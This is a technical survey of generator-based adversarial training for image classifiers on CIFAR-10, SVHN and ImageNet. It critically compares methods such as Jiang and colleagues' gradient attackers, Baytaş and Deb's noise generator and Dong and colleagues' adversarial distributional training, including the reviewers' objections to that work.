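| | generator | 99.3 | 94.7 | 87.1 | 95.2 |
| SVHN, 0.05 | generator | 96.3 | 91.5 | 38.0 | 57.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/256 | none | 91.6 | 57.3 | 1.3 | 22.9 |
| | PGD | 75.3 | 47.6 | 41.2 | 55.7 |
| | generator | 91.1 | 72.8 | 44.3 | 66.7 |
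| CIFAR-10, 8/256, wide network | none | 94.7 | 62.4 | 1.1 | 9.1 |
| | PGD | 83.5 | 67.9 | 60.2 | 68.8 |
| | generator | 91.3 | 73.8 | 49.6 | 62.7 |

On CIFAR-10 with the ordinary network, the generator-trained classifier beat the PGD-trained one in every column. (Wang and Yu write that the PGD-trained network had the best accuracy under PGD, but in their figures it is three points lower.) But the PGD-trained baseline was weak, with a clean accuracy of 75.3%, compared with 87.3% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. When Wang and Yu multiplied the number of filters in each layer by ten, the PGD-trained network led by more than ten points under PGD and by six points on the most damaging black-box attack. The wide network showed the same pattern on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of similar small photographs. Accuracy under PGD was 38.4% with PGD training and 30.3% with the generator. The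 generator's clear advantage on the wide networks was in clean accuracy.

The black-box figures also depend on whether the attacker knows how the target was trained. The most damaging perturbations usually came from a copy trained by the same method as the target, and Wang and Yu suggested that keeping the method secret could be an important part of the defence.

The FGSM results on SVHN show a symptom of gradient masking. The classifier kept 91.5% accuracy against FGSM with full access to it, but only 75.3% against FGSM perturbations computed on a separate PGD-trained network. Full access should never make an attack weaker, so the classifier's own gradient was evidently a poor guide to nearby errors. Ten steps of PGD still reduced accuracy to 38.0%, so the gradients were of some use, but a longer search might have found more errors.

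Training against an attacker that kept learning alongside the classifier worked better against white-box PGD than training against a fixed one. Wang and Yu also trained classifiers on perturbations computed in advance on an undefended network, a version of ensemble adversarial training. Under white-box PGD, these classifiers reached 11.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.7% on SVHN, well below the jointly trained classifiers. Against black-box attacks on those two datasets, each method did better in some comparisons, and Wang and Yu drew no firm conclusion.

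They then trained new generators against the finished CIFAR-10 classifiers. A new generator of the same design cut the accuracy of the jointly trained classifier from 91.1% to 53.7%. Joint training had thus left weaknesses that this kind of generator could find once the classifier stopped changing. Either the cycling described in the previous section or a generator that lags behind the classifier would produce this result. The new generator reduced the accuracy of the PGD-trained classifier only from 75.3% to 71.3%, while PGD reduced it to 41.2%. A generator that receives only the image can therefore miss most of the perturbations that a search on each image finds.

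### What the generator receives

*Generative Adversarial Trainer* (Lee, Han and Lee, 2017) alternated updates between an attack network and a classifier. Wang and Yu, writing two years later, believed they were the first to study such joint training. They distinguished their work from the earlier paper on the grounds that its generator takes the classifier's gradient as input and its two networks optimise different objectives. *Machine vs Machine*, also from 2017, described the contest between a classifier and an attack network as a minimax problem. It reported that FGSM was ineffective against classifiers hardened against gradient attacks, but that an attack network caused error rates above about 90% in them once the perturbation size reached 0.2.

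The last three designs in the comparison come from *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2018), *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks* (Jang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) and *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (Baytaş and Deb, 2021).

| Design | Generator's input | What training rewards | Attacks on one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | gradient | low probability for the correct class, small perturbation | one |
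| Jiang and colleagues | image, with or without gradient | classifier's loss | one |
| Wang and Yu | image (variants: label or noise) | classifier's loss | one (many with noise) |
| Jang and colleagues | image, gradient and noise | strong and diverse attacks | many |
| Baytaş and Deb | noise | distance between clean and attacked features | many, drawn alike for every image |

The gradient matters because it carries current information about the classifier. When θ changes, the gradient changes too, so a generator that receives the gradient produces a different perturbation even before its own parameters φ are updated. A generator that receives only the image has to store what it has learned about the classifier in φ, and each classifier update makes some of that information out of date.

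Lee and colleagues' generator takes only the classifier's gradient as input, which gives the rate at which the probability of the correct class changes with each pixel. Eight convolutional layers turn this gradient into a perturbation, so the network learns its own rule in place of FGSM's sign function. On undefended classifiers, it produced more damaging perturbations than one-step attacks of equal strength when the perturbations were small. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's non-linearity. The one-step attack would be the best possible if the classifier were perfectly linear, but with a non-linear classifier, a network can learn how gradient patterns relate to larger changes in the output.

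Jiang and colleagues tested whether giving the attacker the gradient helps by comparing three attacker networks, all trained to maximise the classifier's loss. The "naive" attacker takes only the image. The gradient attacker takes the image and the gradient of the loss at that image. The two-step attacker applies the gradient attacker once, recomputes the gradient at the attacked image, applies the same network again and projects the combined perturbation back into the budget, like two steps of PGD with a learned rule in place of the sign. All three attackers pass their outputs through tanh and multiply them by ε, and the classifier trains only on attacked images.

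Jiang and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 classifiers against 20-step PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.031. The classifier trained against the naive attacker had 94.5% clean accuracy and 0.01% robust accuracy. Training against the gradient attacker gave 85.8% and 51.2%, and training against the two-step attacker gave 85.4% and 54.3%. For PGD training, they quote 87.3% and 47.0% from Mądry and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, they trained the PGD baseline themselves. It reached 23.8% robust accuracy, compared with 28.7% for the gradient attacker and 31.0% for the two-step attacker. For each method they report the worst of five runs.

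The near-zero result for the naive attacker conflicts with Wang and Yu's result, in which an image-only generator produced classifiers with 44.3% and 49.6% accuracy under ten steps of PGD. Wang and Yu's extra generator steps and gradient penalty may explain the difference. They added the steps to keep the classifier from overpowering the generator, and the penalty to keep the two networks from repeatedly undoing each other's progress. But the experiments also differed in generator, classifier and number of attack steps, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause. An image-only generator can evidently train a partly robust classifier, but it can also fail completely without a visible effect on clean accuracy.

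A learned attacker that receives the gradient can be nearly as strong as a long search. The two-step attacker reduced the accuracy of the classifier it had trained with to 52.7%, compared with 52.1% for 100 steps of PGD. The gradient attacker reduced its own classifier's accuracy to 49.7%, compared with 47.7% for PGD. When Jiang and colleagues instead drew 100,000 random perturbations uniformly from the budget for each test image, the two classifiers still scored about 83%.

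Training with the learned attackers was also faster than training with ten-step PGD, because they computed one or two input gradients per image instead of ten. On one graphics card, an epoch of CIFAR-10 training (one pass through the data) took 1,311 seconds with ten-step PGD, 805 with the two-step attacker, 618 with the gradient attacker and 294 with the naive one. Ordinary training took 107 seconds. Learned attackers save no time over one-step training. Lee and colleagues found that their method took three to four times as long as training on fast gradient attacks.

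Wang and Yu tried two generator inputs that contain even less information than the image. A generator that receives only the class label learns one fixed perturbation per class, ten in all for CIFAR-10. A generator that receives only a vector of Gaussian noise produces varied perturbations, but draws them from the same distribution for every image. The label generator reduced the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier from 91.6% to 11.2%, and the noise generator reduced it to 45.3%. The wide image generator reduced it to 6.1%, not far from the 1.3% reached by PGD. On a second undefended network that none of these attacks had used for training, the image generator reduced accuracy more than PGD did, to 14.7% compared with 22.9%.

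These large differences in attack strength had little effect on the classifiers that trained against the generators. Under white-box PGD, the classifiers scored 33.4% with the wide image generator, 33.6% with a narrower one, 35.2% with noise and 37.7% with labels. Training on a distribution of perturbations that depended on neither the image nor the label therefore worked about as well as training on perturbations made for each image. The wide image generator had led to a score of 44.3% in the main experiment, so something else in the training set-up mattered more than the input. Wang and Yu took a similar view, that step sizes and the number of updates affect the outcome more than the generator's architecture.

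### What training rewards

Most of these generators earn the classifier's loss on attacked images. Lee and colleagues chose a different reward and also replaced the hard budget with a price. Their generator minimises

F_y(x + G) + c · ‖G‖²,

where F_y is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label, G is the perturbation and ‖G‖ its L2 norm. If the price c is too low, the generator produces huge perturbations that fool the classifier trivially. If it is too high, the perturbation shrinks to nothing. Lee and colleagues had to search for a suitable value.

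The first term is a probability, so it can fall by at most 1. Once an image is misclassified, a larger perturbation barely lowers this term but increases the penalty on perturbation size. The size of the attack therefore varies from image to image. Lee and colleagues think this helped training, since one-step attacks apply the same perturbation size to every image, however easily the classifier misclassifies it. The drawback is that no fixed ε describes the attacks on which the classifier trained.

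The classifier minimised the average of its cross-entropy on clean and attacked images. The two networks took alternating training steps, and the generator's learning rate was a thousand times smaller than the classifier's. Lee and colleagues presented the method partly as a way to improve ordinary accuracy. Over 50 runs with a deliberately small network, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 77.5% to 80.3%, compared with 78.1% for training on FGSM-type attacks. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 44.3% to 50.4%, compared with 45.7% for the better of two kinds of one-step training. They also found the classifier more robust than an FGSM-trained one. But they tested it only with one-step attacks, and Mądry and colleagues had networks that resisted such attacks but had no robustness against PGD.

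The reward of Baytaş and Deb does not use labels at all. Their generator turns 640 random numbers into a perturbation, which they add to every image in a batch, and training maximises the optimal transport distance between the clean and the attacked batch. This distance is the lowest total cost of matching one set of points to another:

D = min over T of Σ_ij T_ij ‖f(x_i) − f(x'_j)‖².

Here f(x) is the feature vector the classifier computes before its final layer, and T_ij is the share of clean image i matched to attacked image j. The entries of T are non-negative, and each image's shares add up to its weight in the batch. Because D compares two whole batches, training does not reward the generator for specialising in the errors of single images.

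The distance D does not reliably measure how harmful an attack is. Suppose a batch has two images of different classes, with features at 0 and 10, and an attack swaps their features. The classifier now gets both images wrong, but the set of features is unchanged, so D is zero. A perturbation can also move every feature vector a long way without changing any predicted label. The reward therefore encourages the generator to disturb the features in general, and how many errors this causes depends on the classifier.

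The classifier minimises its cross-entropy on attacked images plus the same distance D, which trains it to give clean and attacked images similar features. Baytaş and Deb used a wide residual network and an L∞ budget of 8/255. They tested with FGSM, with PGD, with the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), an iterative attack that optimises a different loss, and with AdvGAN, a separate attack network trained against the finished classifier. For CIFAR-10 they report the following accuracies, in per cent:

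| Attack | Noise generator | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| none | 94.2 | 87.3 |
| FGSM | 80.0 | 62.6 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 69.0 | 49.7 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 57.5 | 45.9 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 48.6 | 45.3 |
| CW, 20 steps | 41.2 | 47.0 |
| CW, 100 steps | 27.5 | 46.5 |
| AdvGAN | 72.4 | 85.0 |

Baytaş and Deb concluded that their method was more robust than PGD training and the other generative methods. The table supports this only for weak attacks. When PGD went from 7 to 100 steps, their classifier's accuracy fell by 20 points and the PGD-trained classifier's by about four. Accuracy that is still falling as the attack takes more steps is a poor estimate of worst-case accuracy. Under 100 steps of CW, their classifier was 19 points less accurate than the PGD-trained one. It also did worse against AdvGAN, so training on samples from one generator gave less protection against another generator than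 PGD training did. On CIFAR-100, their classifier's accuracy fell much less, from 49.5% under 7 steps of PGD to 38.3% under 100 steps of CW, and stayed well above that of the PGD-trained classifier, which scored 22.9% under the latter attack.

An ablation tested the two uses of D separately. Removing D from the classifier's objective lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 from 57.5% to 24.6%. Keeping D there but replacing it with cross-entropy in the generator's reward lowered accuracy by only 5.5 points. Robustness on this dataset came mostly from how the classifier trained on the attacks and much less from what the generator maximised. The reward mattered more on SVHN, where accuracy was 60.5% with the full method, 29.3% with the cross-entropy reward and 6.7% without D in the classifier's objective.

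Jiang and colleagues also tried a feature-based reward from adversarial interpolation training, which scores a perturbation by comparing the attacked image's internal features with those of another, randomly chosen image. That method also alters the training label. When their gradient attacker replaced the usual one-step search, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 67.8% to 79.2% under 100 steps of PGD, and from 61.7% to 73.5% under 100 steps of CW. The new accuracies are about 31 points (PGD) and 20 points (CW) higher than those for the same attacker with the ordinary loss as its reward. Gains this large from a change of objective need to be tested with other attacks before one treats them as real robustness.

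### Mode collapse and rewards for diversity

A generator that receives noise as input may learn to ignore it and repeat one perturbation, a failure known as mode collapse. In an image GAN, mode collapse means that the generator produces only a few of the many kinds of image in the real data, and the discriminator can in principle penalise the lack of variety. An attack generator has no real attacks to match, and against a fixed classifier, a reward for average loss alone favours a point mass, a distribution that puts all its probability on a single perturbation.

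Suppose an image has two very different perturbations, A with a loss of 3.0 and B with a loss of 2.9. A generator that picks A with probability p earns 2.9 + 0.1p on average, so training pushes p to 1 and B disappears from the classifier's training data, although B is almost as harmful. Now add a reward for diversity. Let d be the distance between A and B, and pay the generator λd whenever two independent draws differ, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). The total is

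2.9 + 0.1p + 2λd · p(1 − p),

and its maximum is at p = 1/2 + 0.1/(4λd), provided that this is below 1. With λd = 0.1 the generator picks A 75% of the time and B 25%. With λd = 0.05 or less it still collapses onto A. A diversity reward therefore has to be large enough to outweigh the differences in loss, and the attacker gives up some average damage in exchange for variety. An entropy term is another way to pay for spread.

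Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017), in *NAG*, used a reward of this kind for universal perturbations, which fool a classifier on most images without being tailored to any of them. Their Network for Adversary Generation turns ten random numbers into a perturbation of a 224 × 224 colour photograph, with tanh limiting each change to 10 on the pixel scale of 0 to 255. The target classifier is already trained and stays fixed, so this is not joint training. The generator minimises

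−log(1 − q_c) − λ · (diversity),

where c is the class the classifier chose for the clean image and q_c the probability it still gives to that class after the attack. The first term falls as the classifier abandons its original answer.

To compute the diversity term, the program draws a batch of perturbations and adds one to each image. It then shuffles the perturbations, so that every image receives a different one, and runs the classifier again. The reward is the cosine distance between the classifier's two vectors of class probabilities for the same image. If the generator's output doesn't depend on its noise input, the two perturbations are identical and the reward is zero. The term therefore rewards the generator when different noise vectors lead to different wrong answers.

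Mopuri and colleagues trained separate generators for seven classifiers of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The perturbations changed between 77.6% and 96.4% of the predicted labels on 50,000 test images, depending on the classifier, when averaged over 100 samples from each generator. To measure variety, they found the smallest number of labels that made up 95% of the classifier's predictions on attacked images. For the VGG-F classifier, this number was 257 with the generator and 173 with an earlier method that computes one universal perturbation at a time.

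Raising λ reduced the share of labels changed but increased the number of labels needed to cover 95% of the answers, as the two-perturbation example predicts. For a ResNet-50 classifier, the figures were 89.0% and 253 labels at λ = 0.1, 86.6% and 315 at λ = 1, and 76.3% and 348 at λ = 10.

Counting labels measures variety only indirectly, however, because one perturbation can scatter different images over many classes. A collapsed generator would therefore not necessarily score low. Repeated runs of the earlier method gave nearly identical perturbations, yet its count was still 173. Mopuri and colleagues have some more direct evidence of variety. Samples from their generator look visibly different, and perturbations along the line between two noise vectors change smoothly and keep fooling the classifier. But the generator's input is ten random numbers, so its outputs form at most a ten-dimensional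 surface in a space of 150,528 pixel values. The samples can be diverse and still leave out nearly all the perturbations that another attack might find. Longer noise vectors of 50 or 100 numbers gave similar fooling rates and less visible variety.

Jang and colleagues brought diversity into joint training by proposing a recursive, stochastic generator, designed to make the attacks stronger and more varied. They describe earlier generators as deterministic networks that create a perturbation in one shot. According to Baytaş and Deb, the new generator takes noise, the image and its gradient as input, builds up the perturbation over repeated applications, and has an additional loss that rewards diversity. It combines the two-step attacker's use of fresh gradients with a distribution of perturbations for each image.

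Jang and colleagues report better robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under several white-box and black-box attacks. Baytaş and Deb quote their CIFAR-10 accuracies as 78.9% without an attack, 45.8% under FGSM, 39.7% under ten steps of PGD, 38.4% under 100 steps and 37.8% under 100 steps of CW. These are lower than the figures of Jiang and colleagues, although Baytaş and Deb write that Jang's method improved on Jiang's. The numbers come from separate papers, so they are not enough to show which attacker trains the more robust classifier. The accuracy of Jang's classifier falls by only two points between the weakest and the strongest of the three iterative tests, while that of Baytaş and Deb's noise-only classifier falls by almost 38. Diversity may have contributed to this smaller drop, but so may the gradient input, which the noise-only generator lacks.

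Baytaş and Deb used no separate diversity term and expected variety to come from the noise input and the transport distance. They had observed that tanh in the last layer pushed most pixel changes to the edge of the budget, so they removed it and clipped the output to the range from −ε to ε instead. With clipping, however, the generator gets no gradient from a pixel whose raw output lies outside that range, because a small change to that output has no effect on the perturbation.

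To check for collapse, they drew 100 perturbations for each CIFAR-10 test image at 174 points during training and measured how far each attacked image lay from the clean one in the classifier's feature space. The average distance shrank as the classifier became more robust, while the standard deviation of the 100 distances stayed about the same. The standard deviation would have been zero if the generator had repeated a single perturbation, so complete collapse did not occur. But the measure uses only each sample's distance from the clean image, so it can miss a lack of diversity when the perturbations all move the features in one direction by different amounts. It can also wrongly suggest collapse when they move the features equally far in many directions.

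## Adversarial distributional training, 2020

The training objectives in the previous section rewarded variety only indirectly, if at all, through the spread of the classifier's predictions or the distance between the generator's outputs. In adversarial distributional training (ADT), Dong and colleagues added the entropy of the attack distribution to the objective. They tried three ways of representing that distribution, from a separate Gaussian for each image to a single generator for all images, so their results give an estimate of how much robustness a defender loses by using an amortised attacker.

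### Expected loss plus entropy

The objective is

min over θ of E[ max over p of { E[ L(θ, x + δ, y) ] + λH(p) } ].

The outer average is over the data, and the inner average is over perturbations δ drawn from p. Each image has its own p, which can be any distribution over perturbations within the L∞ budget. H(p) = −E[log p(δ)] is the entropy, which grows as p spreads out its probability. λ sets the weight of the entropy in the attacker's objective.

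When λ is zero, only the average loss counts, so a point mass on a single worst perturbation is optimal and ADT becomes ordinary adversarial training.

Suppose an image has only two possible perturbations, A with a loss of 1.0 and B with a loss of 0.9. An attacker who picks A with probability p earns

0.9 + 0.1p + λ[ −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) ].

The derivative with respect to p is 0.1 − λ log(p/(1 − p)), which is zero when p/(1 − p) = exp(0.1/λ). In general, the best distribution gives each perturbation a probability proportional to exp(loss/λ). The attacker picks A 52.5% of the time at λ = 1, 73% at λ = 0.1, and 99.995% at λ = 0.01. B keeps some probability whenever λ is above zero, because the entropy becomes infinitely steep as p approaches 1. In contrast, the previous section's reward for distance between draws allowed a complete collapse when the reward was small.

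At the best distribution, the attacker's objective equals λ log Σ exp(loss/λ). Apart from a constant, this is the softened maximum of Meunier and colleagues, with λ in place of their α. A larger λ therefore moves training from the worst-case loss towards the average loss.

Real perturbations form a continuum, where volume matters as well as loss. If A and B are regions instead of points, with the same two losses, then at λ = 0.01 B receives more probability than A when it has more than 22,026 times the volume. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and in 3,072 dimensions a region only 0.33% wider in every direction has that much more volume. The ideal distribution thus favours broad regions of high loss, and it may give almost no probability to a more damaging perturbation in a very small region.

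To train the classifier, Dong and colleagues need to know how the attacker's maximum changes with θ. They prove that if there is a single best distribution, the gradient of the maximum is the gradient of the average loss under that distribution. A program can therefore fit the distribution first, hold it fixed and then update θ. The proof requires the densities to be bounded and equicontinuous. Equicontinuity puts a common limit on how steeply they can change, which excludes ever narrower spikes. Gaussians satisfy the condition if their means and standard deviations stay within fixed limits. Dong and colleagues acknowledge in the supplementary material that they have no proof that the most flexible of their three versions satisfies it. The theorem also assumes that the attacker reaches the true maximum, which none of the three algorithms guarantees.

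### Three ways to represent the distribution

The first version fits a separate Gaussian to every image, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of the 3,072 values. A sample u from this Gaussian becomes the perturbation δ = ε · tanh(u). The negative log-density of a sample, whose average is the entropy, has an exact formula:

−log p(δ) = Σ_j [ r_j²/2 + ½ log 2π + log σ_j + log(1 − tanh² u_j) + log ε ],

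where r_j is the standard Gaussian draw behind u_j. The term log σ_j rewards a wide Gaussian. The term log(1 − tanh² u_j) discourages changes near the edge of the budget, where tanh flattens out and squeezes the samples together. It is 0 at u_j = 0 and −4.6 at u_j = 3, where the pixel value has changed by 99.5% of ε. FGSM pushes every pixel to that edge, so the entropy term draws the distribution away from such attacks.

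For each batch of images, the program:

1. starts with a new μ and σ for every image;
2. draws five perturbations per image and uses the reparameterisation trick to estimate how μ and σ should change;
3. takes a gradient step on μ and σ, and repeats the second step until it has taken seven;
4. updates θ to lower the average loss under the fitted distributions.

The attacker needs 35 forward and backward passes through the classifier for each image, compared with seven for PGD with the same number of steps. According to the supplementary material, an epoch takes nearly five times as long as with PGD training.

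The second version, the amortised Gaussian, uses a generator with parameters φ that outputs μ and σ for any image in one pass. Jiang and colleagues had found that a generator performs poorly when it receives only the image, so Dong and colleagues also supply the gradient of the classifier's loss at the clean image and at its FGSM example. For each batch, the program draws one perturbation per image, uses it to compute gradients for both θ and φ, and updates each network once. An epoch takes about half as long as with PGD training.

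The third version, the implicit generator, also takes 64 random numbers z, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and outputs a perturbation directly. It is about as fast as the second version. Because it outputs samples without a density, its entropy has no exact formula.

Dong and colleagues replace the entropy with a lower bound. The mutual information between z and δ can be written in two ways,

H(δ) − H(δ|z) = H(z) − H(z|δ),

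and rearranging gives

H(δ) = H(z) − H(z|δ) + H(δ|z).

H(z) depends only on the choice of noise and is therefore constant. H(δ|z) is also constant if one treats the generator's output as slightly blurred by Gaussian noise of fixed width. To raise the entropy of δ, the generator must then reduce H(z|δ), the uncertainty about z that remains for someone who sees the perturbation. A second network, q, tries to recover z from δ, which gives the bound

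H(δ) ≥ E[ log q(z|δ) ] + constant.

Training adjusts both the generator and q to increase the right-hand side. The reward is high when each z leads to a recognisably different perturbation, and low when the generator ignores z, because the perturbation then gives q no information about z.

This does not require the attacks to differ in any important way. A generator could encode z in a faint pattern of pixels that does not affect how the perturbation fools the classifier, and q could learn to recover z from it. The 64 random numbers also limit how much the perturbations of one image can vary, as the ten random numbers did in the generator of Mopuri and colleagues.

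### Results against PGD training and TRADES

Dong and colleagues trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, and on SVHN with 4/255. They set λ to 0.01. The main baseline was training with seven steps of PGD. Their test attacks included PGD with 20 and 100 steps, PGD with the CW loss, and a feature attack, which pushes an image's internal features towards those of an image from another class and makes 200 attempts per image. The table below gives accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The last column counts an image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack they tried.

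| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | CW | Feature attack | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.9 | 50.0 | 49.4 | 50.2 | 50.5 | 48.3 |
| Feature scattering | 90.0 | 70.9 | 68.8 | 58.5 | 37.5 | 37.4 |
| ADT, per-image Gaussian | 86.9 | 52.2 | 51.7 | 52.5 | 52.4 | 50.6 |
| ADT, amortised Gaussian | 87.8 | 52.0 | 51.3 | 51.8 | 52.0 | 50.0 |
| ADT, implicit generator | 88.0 | 52.3 | 51.2 | 52.7 | 51.9 | 49.8 |

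The three versions of ADT beat PGD training by 1.5 to 2.3 points when all attacks were counted. They beat it by 2.3 to 2.6 points on CIFAR-100 and by 0.8 to 2.2 points on SVHN.

Feature scattering, an earlier defence, looks far more robust than the others under PGD, but the feature attack reduces its accuracy to 37.5%. No attack in the table causes a comparable drop for ADT. This is consistent with the conjecture that a learned distribution covers the examples that various attacks find, but it is not strong evidence, because the PGD-trained classifier shows no such drop either.

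Dong and colleagues also combined ADT with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. TRADES minimizes the loss on clean images plus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classifier's outputs on the clean and attacked versions of an image. A larger β raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. With β = 6, accuracy under all attacks was 52.6% for TRADES alone and between 53.7% and 54.2% with ADT. With β = 1, it was 47.8% for TRADES alone and between 49.1% and 50.8% with ADT. Clean accuracy also rose slightly in every case.

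They checked for gradient masking with attacks that do not use the classifier's gradients. One of these, SPSA, estimates the gradient from the classifier's outputs on many slightly altered inputs. With 2,048 inputs per estimate, the PGD-trained network's accuracy was 54.4% and the ADT networks' accuracies were between 55.7% and 56.3%. These accuracies are higher than under white-box attacks, as expected when the gradients are informative.

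Dong and colleagues attribute the gains to more diverse training attacks. For 100 test images, they compared samples from a learned Gaussian with PGD examples from random starting points, both computed against an undefended network. The average L2 distance between two perturbations of the same image was 1.95 for the Gaussian and 1.56 for PGD. Two perturbations drawn uniformly from within a budget of 8/255 are about 1.42 apart. However, independent noise in each pixel produces large distances in 3,072 dimensions even if every sample is a noisy copy of the same attack, so the distance alone cannot show that the Gaussian contains different kinds of attack.

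A smoother loss is another possible explanation for the gains. Dong and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss around 1,000 test images by the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives. It averaged 1.83 for an undefended network, 0.024 after PGD training, and between 0.018 and 0.021 after ADT. Training on a cloud of points around an attack may smooth the loss whether or not the cloud resembles a real adversary's attacks.

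### The reviewers' objections

A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, noted that other groups had published PGD-trained networks with higher robust accuracy than the paper's baseline. The reviewer also found the significance of the gains hard to judge without repeated runs.

In response, Dong and colleagues retrained the PGD baseline and all three versions of ADT with the settings of a stronger published baseline. These included early stopping, which ends training before robustness on new images declines, and a better-chosen penalty on large parameters. The new PGD baseline reached 54.2% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, up from 49.4%. The per-image Gaussian reached 55.0%, the amortised Gaussian 54.6% and the implicit generator 54.4%. Their gains over the baseline shrank from 2.3, 1.9 and 1.8 points to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2.

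They also trained each system three times with the original settings. The standard deviation between runs was at most 0.3 points under PGD, so chance does not explain the original gains of about two points. But variation of this size could explain the gains of 0.4 and 0.2 points over the stronger baseline. According to the meta-review, which summarises the reviewers' discussion, the criticism was well addressed. The new results answer the question about the baseline, and they also show that better training settings improve robustness more than a learned distribution does.

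A second reviewer objected that ADT, like the methods it criticises, trains against only one attack, albeit one that produces distributions. The reviewer asked why an entropy term should find the right balance between diverse and damaging perturbations, and noted that a later attack might defeat ADT. The comparison with feature scattering may also have benefited from hindsight, because the feature attack was newer than that defence. Dong and colleagues replied that no empirical defence can rule out being defeated by a future attack, and that they would release their code and trained networks for others to test. The reviewer remained unsure about unseen attacks but recommended acceptance, since the same doubt applies to the whole field.

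Another reviewer questioned the role of entropy. Dong and colleagues had trained the amortised Gaussian with the entropy weight λ set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Raising λ generally increased entropy and improved robustness, until λ became too large. The reviewer noticed that the classifier trained without the entropy term did comparably well, and suggested that a generator shared across all images may not collapse to a point even without that term. Testing this would require the same comparison for the per-image Gaussian. Dong and colleagues answered that accuracy at λ = 0 was about 50%, similar to PGD training, and that the entropy term added more than two points. The published study of λ still covers only the amortised Gaussian.

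The strength of the entropy term is also unclear. The plotted average entropies for different values of λ lie between about −30 and 0. (The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative.) But no distribution within a budget of 8/255 can have a total entropy above 3,072 × ln(16/255), or about −8,500. The plot must therefore show some other quantity, perhaps an average per pixel value. If the training objective also used such an average, the reward for entropy was about 3,000 times weaker than the formula suggests, and the preference for broad regions was correspondingly weaker.

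### What amortisation loses

An amortised attacker could produce weaker attacks than a search on each image, and training against it could make the classifier less robust. To measure the first effect, Dong and colleagues trained new generators against classifiers that were already trained, and compared them with a per-image Gaussian fitted in 20 steps with ten samples each. The PGD-trained network's accuracy was 50.0% under both the per-image Gaussian and 20-step PGD, 50.5% under the amortised Gaussian, and 50.4% under the implicit generator. On the ADT-trained networks, accuracy was about one percentage point higher under either generator than under the per-image Gaussian. The difference was larger on an undefended network, which classified more than 9% of images correctly under either generator and none under the per-image Gaussian.

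These gaps are small compared with the one in Wang and Yu, whose image-only generator was about 30 points weaker than PGD against a PGD-trained classifier. The gradients that Dong and colleagues give their generators probably account for much of the improvement.

The effect on the trained classifier is harder to determine. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. The baseline is TRADES in the two TRADES rows and PGD training in the others.

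| Data and settings | Attack | Baseline | Per-image Gaussian | Amortised Gaussian | Implicit generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | all | 48.3 | 50.6 | 50.0 | 49.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | all | 24.5 | 27.1 | 26.9 | 26.8 |
| SVHN | all | 73.4 | 75.6 | 75.0 | 74.1 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES, β = 1 | all | 47.8 | 49.1 | 50.8 | 50.1 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES, β = 6 | all | 52.6 | 54.2 | 54.1 | 53.7 |
| CIFAR-10, stronger settings | PGD, 100 steps | 54.2 | 55.0 | 54.6 | 54.4 |
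| CIFAR-10, mean of three runs | PGD, 100 steps | 49.3 | 51.9 | 52.5 | 50.9 |

In most rows, the amortised Gaussian loses about half a point or less. Dong and colleagues suspect that a generator of limited size cannot learn the right region for every image. But with TRADES at β = 1 the amortised Gaussian is 1.7 points ahead, and it is also ahead in the average of three runs. The half-point loss is therefore a rough estimate, and it may be zero in some settings. Amortising also cuts training time to about a tenth. The implicit generator can represent more kinds of distribution but is never better than the amortised Gaussian in this table, possibly because the added flexibility makes it harder to train.

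In their supplementary material, Dong and colleagues also compare the two generators with Jiang and colleagues' deterministic one. They could not reproduce Jiang and colleagues' results with the published configuration, so they trained that method with their own settings and the same classifier and generator architecture as for ADT. The resulting classifier scored 47.1% under 100 steps of PGD, compared with 51.3% for the amortised Gaussian and 51.2% for the implicit generator. This gap of about four points is much larger than any loss from amortisation, which suggests that a generator benefits from producing a distribution instead of a single perturbation. However, the deterministic method also did worse than PGD training here, whereas Jiang and colleagues had reported that it did better, so the failed reproduction may have exaggerated the gap.

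### Successors, 2024 to 2026

"Distributional" has an older meaning in this field, from distributionally robust optimisation, which prepares a classifier for shifts in the data distribution as a whole. ADT instead gives each image its own distribution of perturbations. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the older meaning.

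A closer successor moves the attack distribution from the image to the classifier's internal features. Its first version appeared in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Uncertainty-Aware Distributional Adversarial Training* (Dong, Qu and colleagues, 2024). (Junhao Dong, who led this work, is not the Yinpeng Dong who led ADT.) The method computes one attacked image with PGD and passes it through the classifier's first layers to produce feature maps. It summarises each map by its mean and variance, treats these statistics as uncertain, and draws new values for them. The remaining layers then train on features with the altered statistics. To limit the computation needed to estimate the uncertainty, the 2024 version reuses the intermediate points of the PGD search and attacked images from earlier epochs.

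To support a Gaussian model, Dong, Qu and colleagues generated 1,000 PGD examples for each CIFAR-10 image and applied a standard normality test to the examples' features. They report that 97.4% passed, which means only that the test found no clear departure from a Gaussian. Because every example came from PGD, the result does not show whether the same Gaussian covers other attacks.

Earlier distributional methods compared each attacked image with a fixed clean image, which teaches the classifier the wrong answer if it already misclassifies that clean image. The new method moves the clean image one gradient step in the direction that lowers its loss and uses the result as the reference. It also penalises differences between the loss gradients at the attacked image and at the reference.

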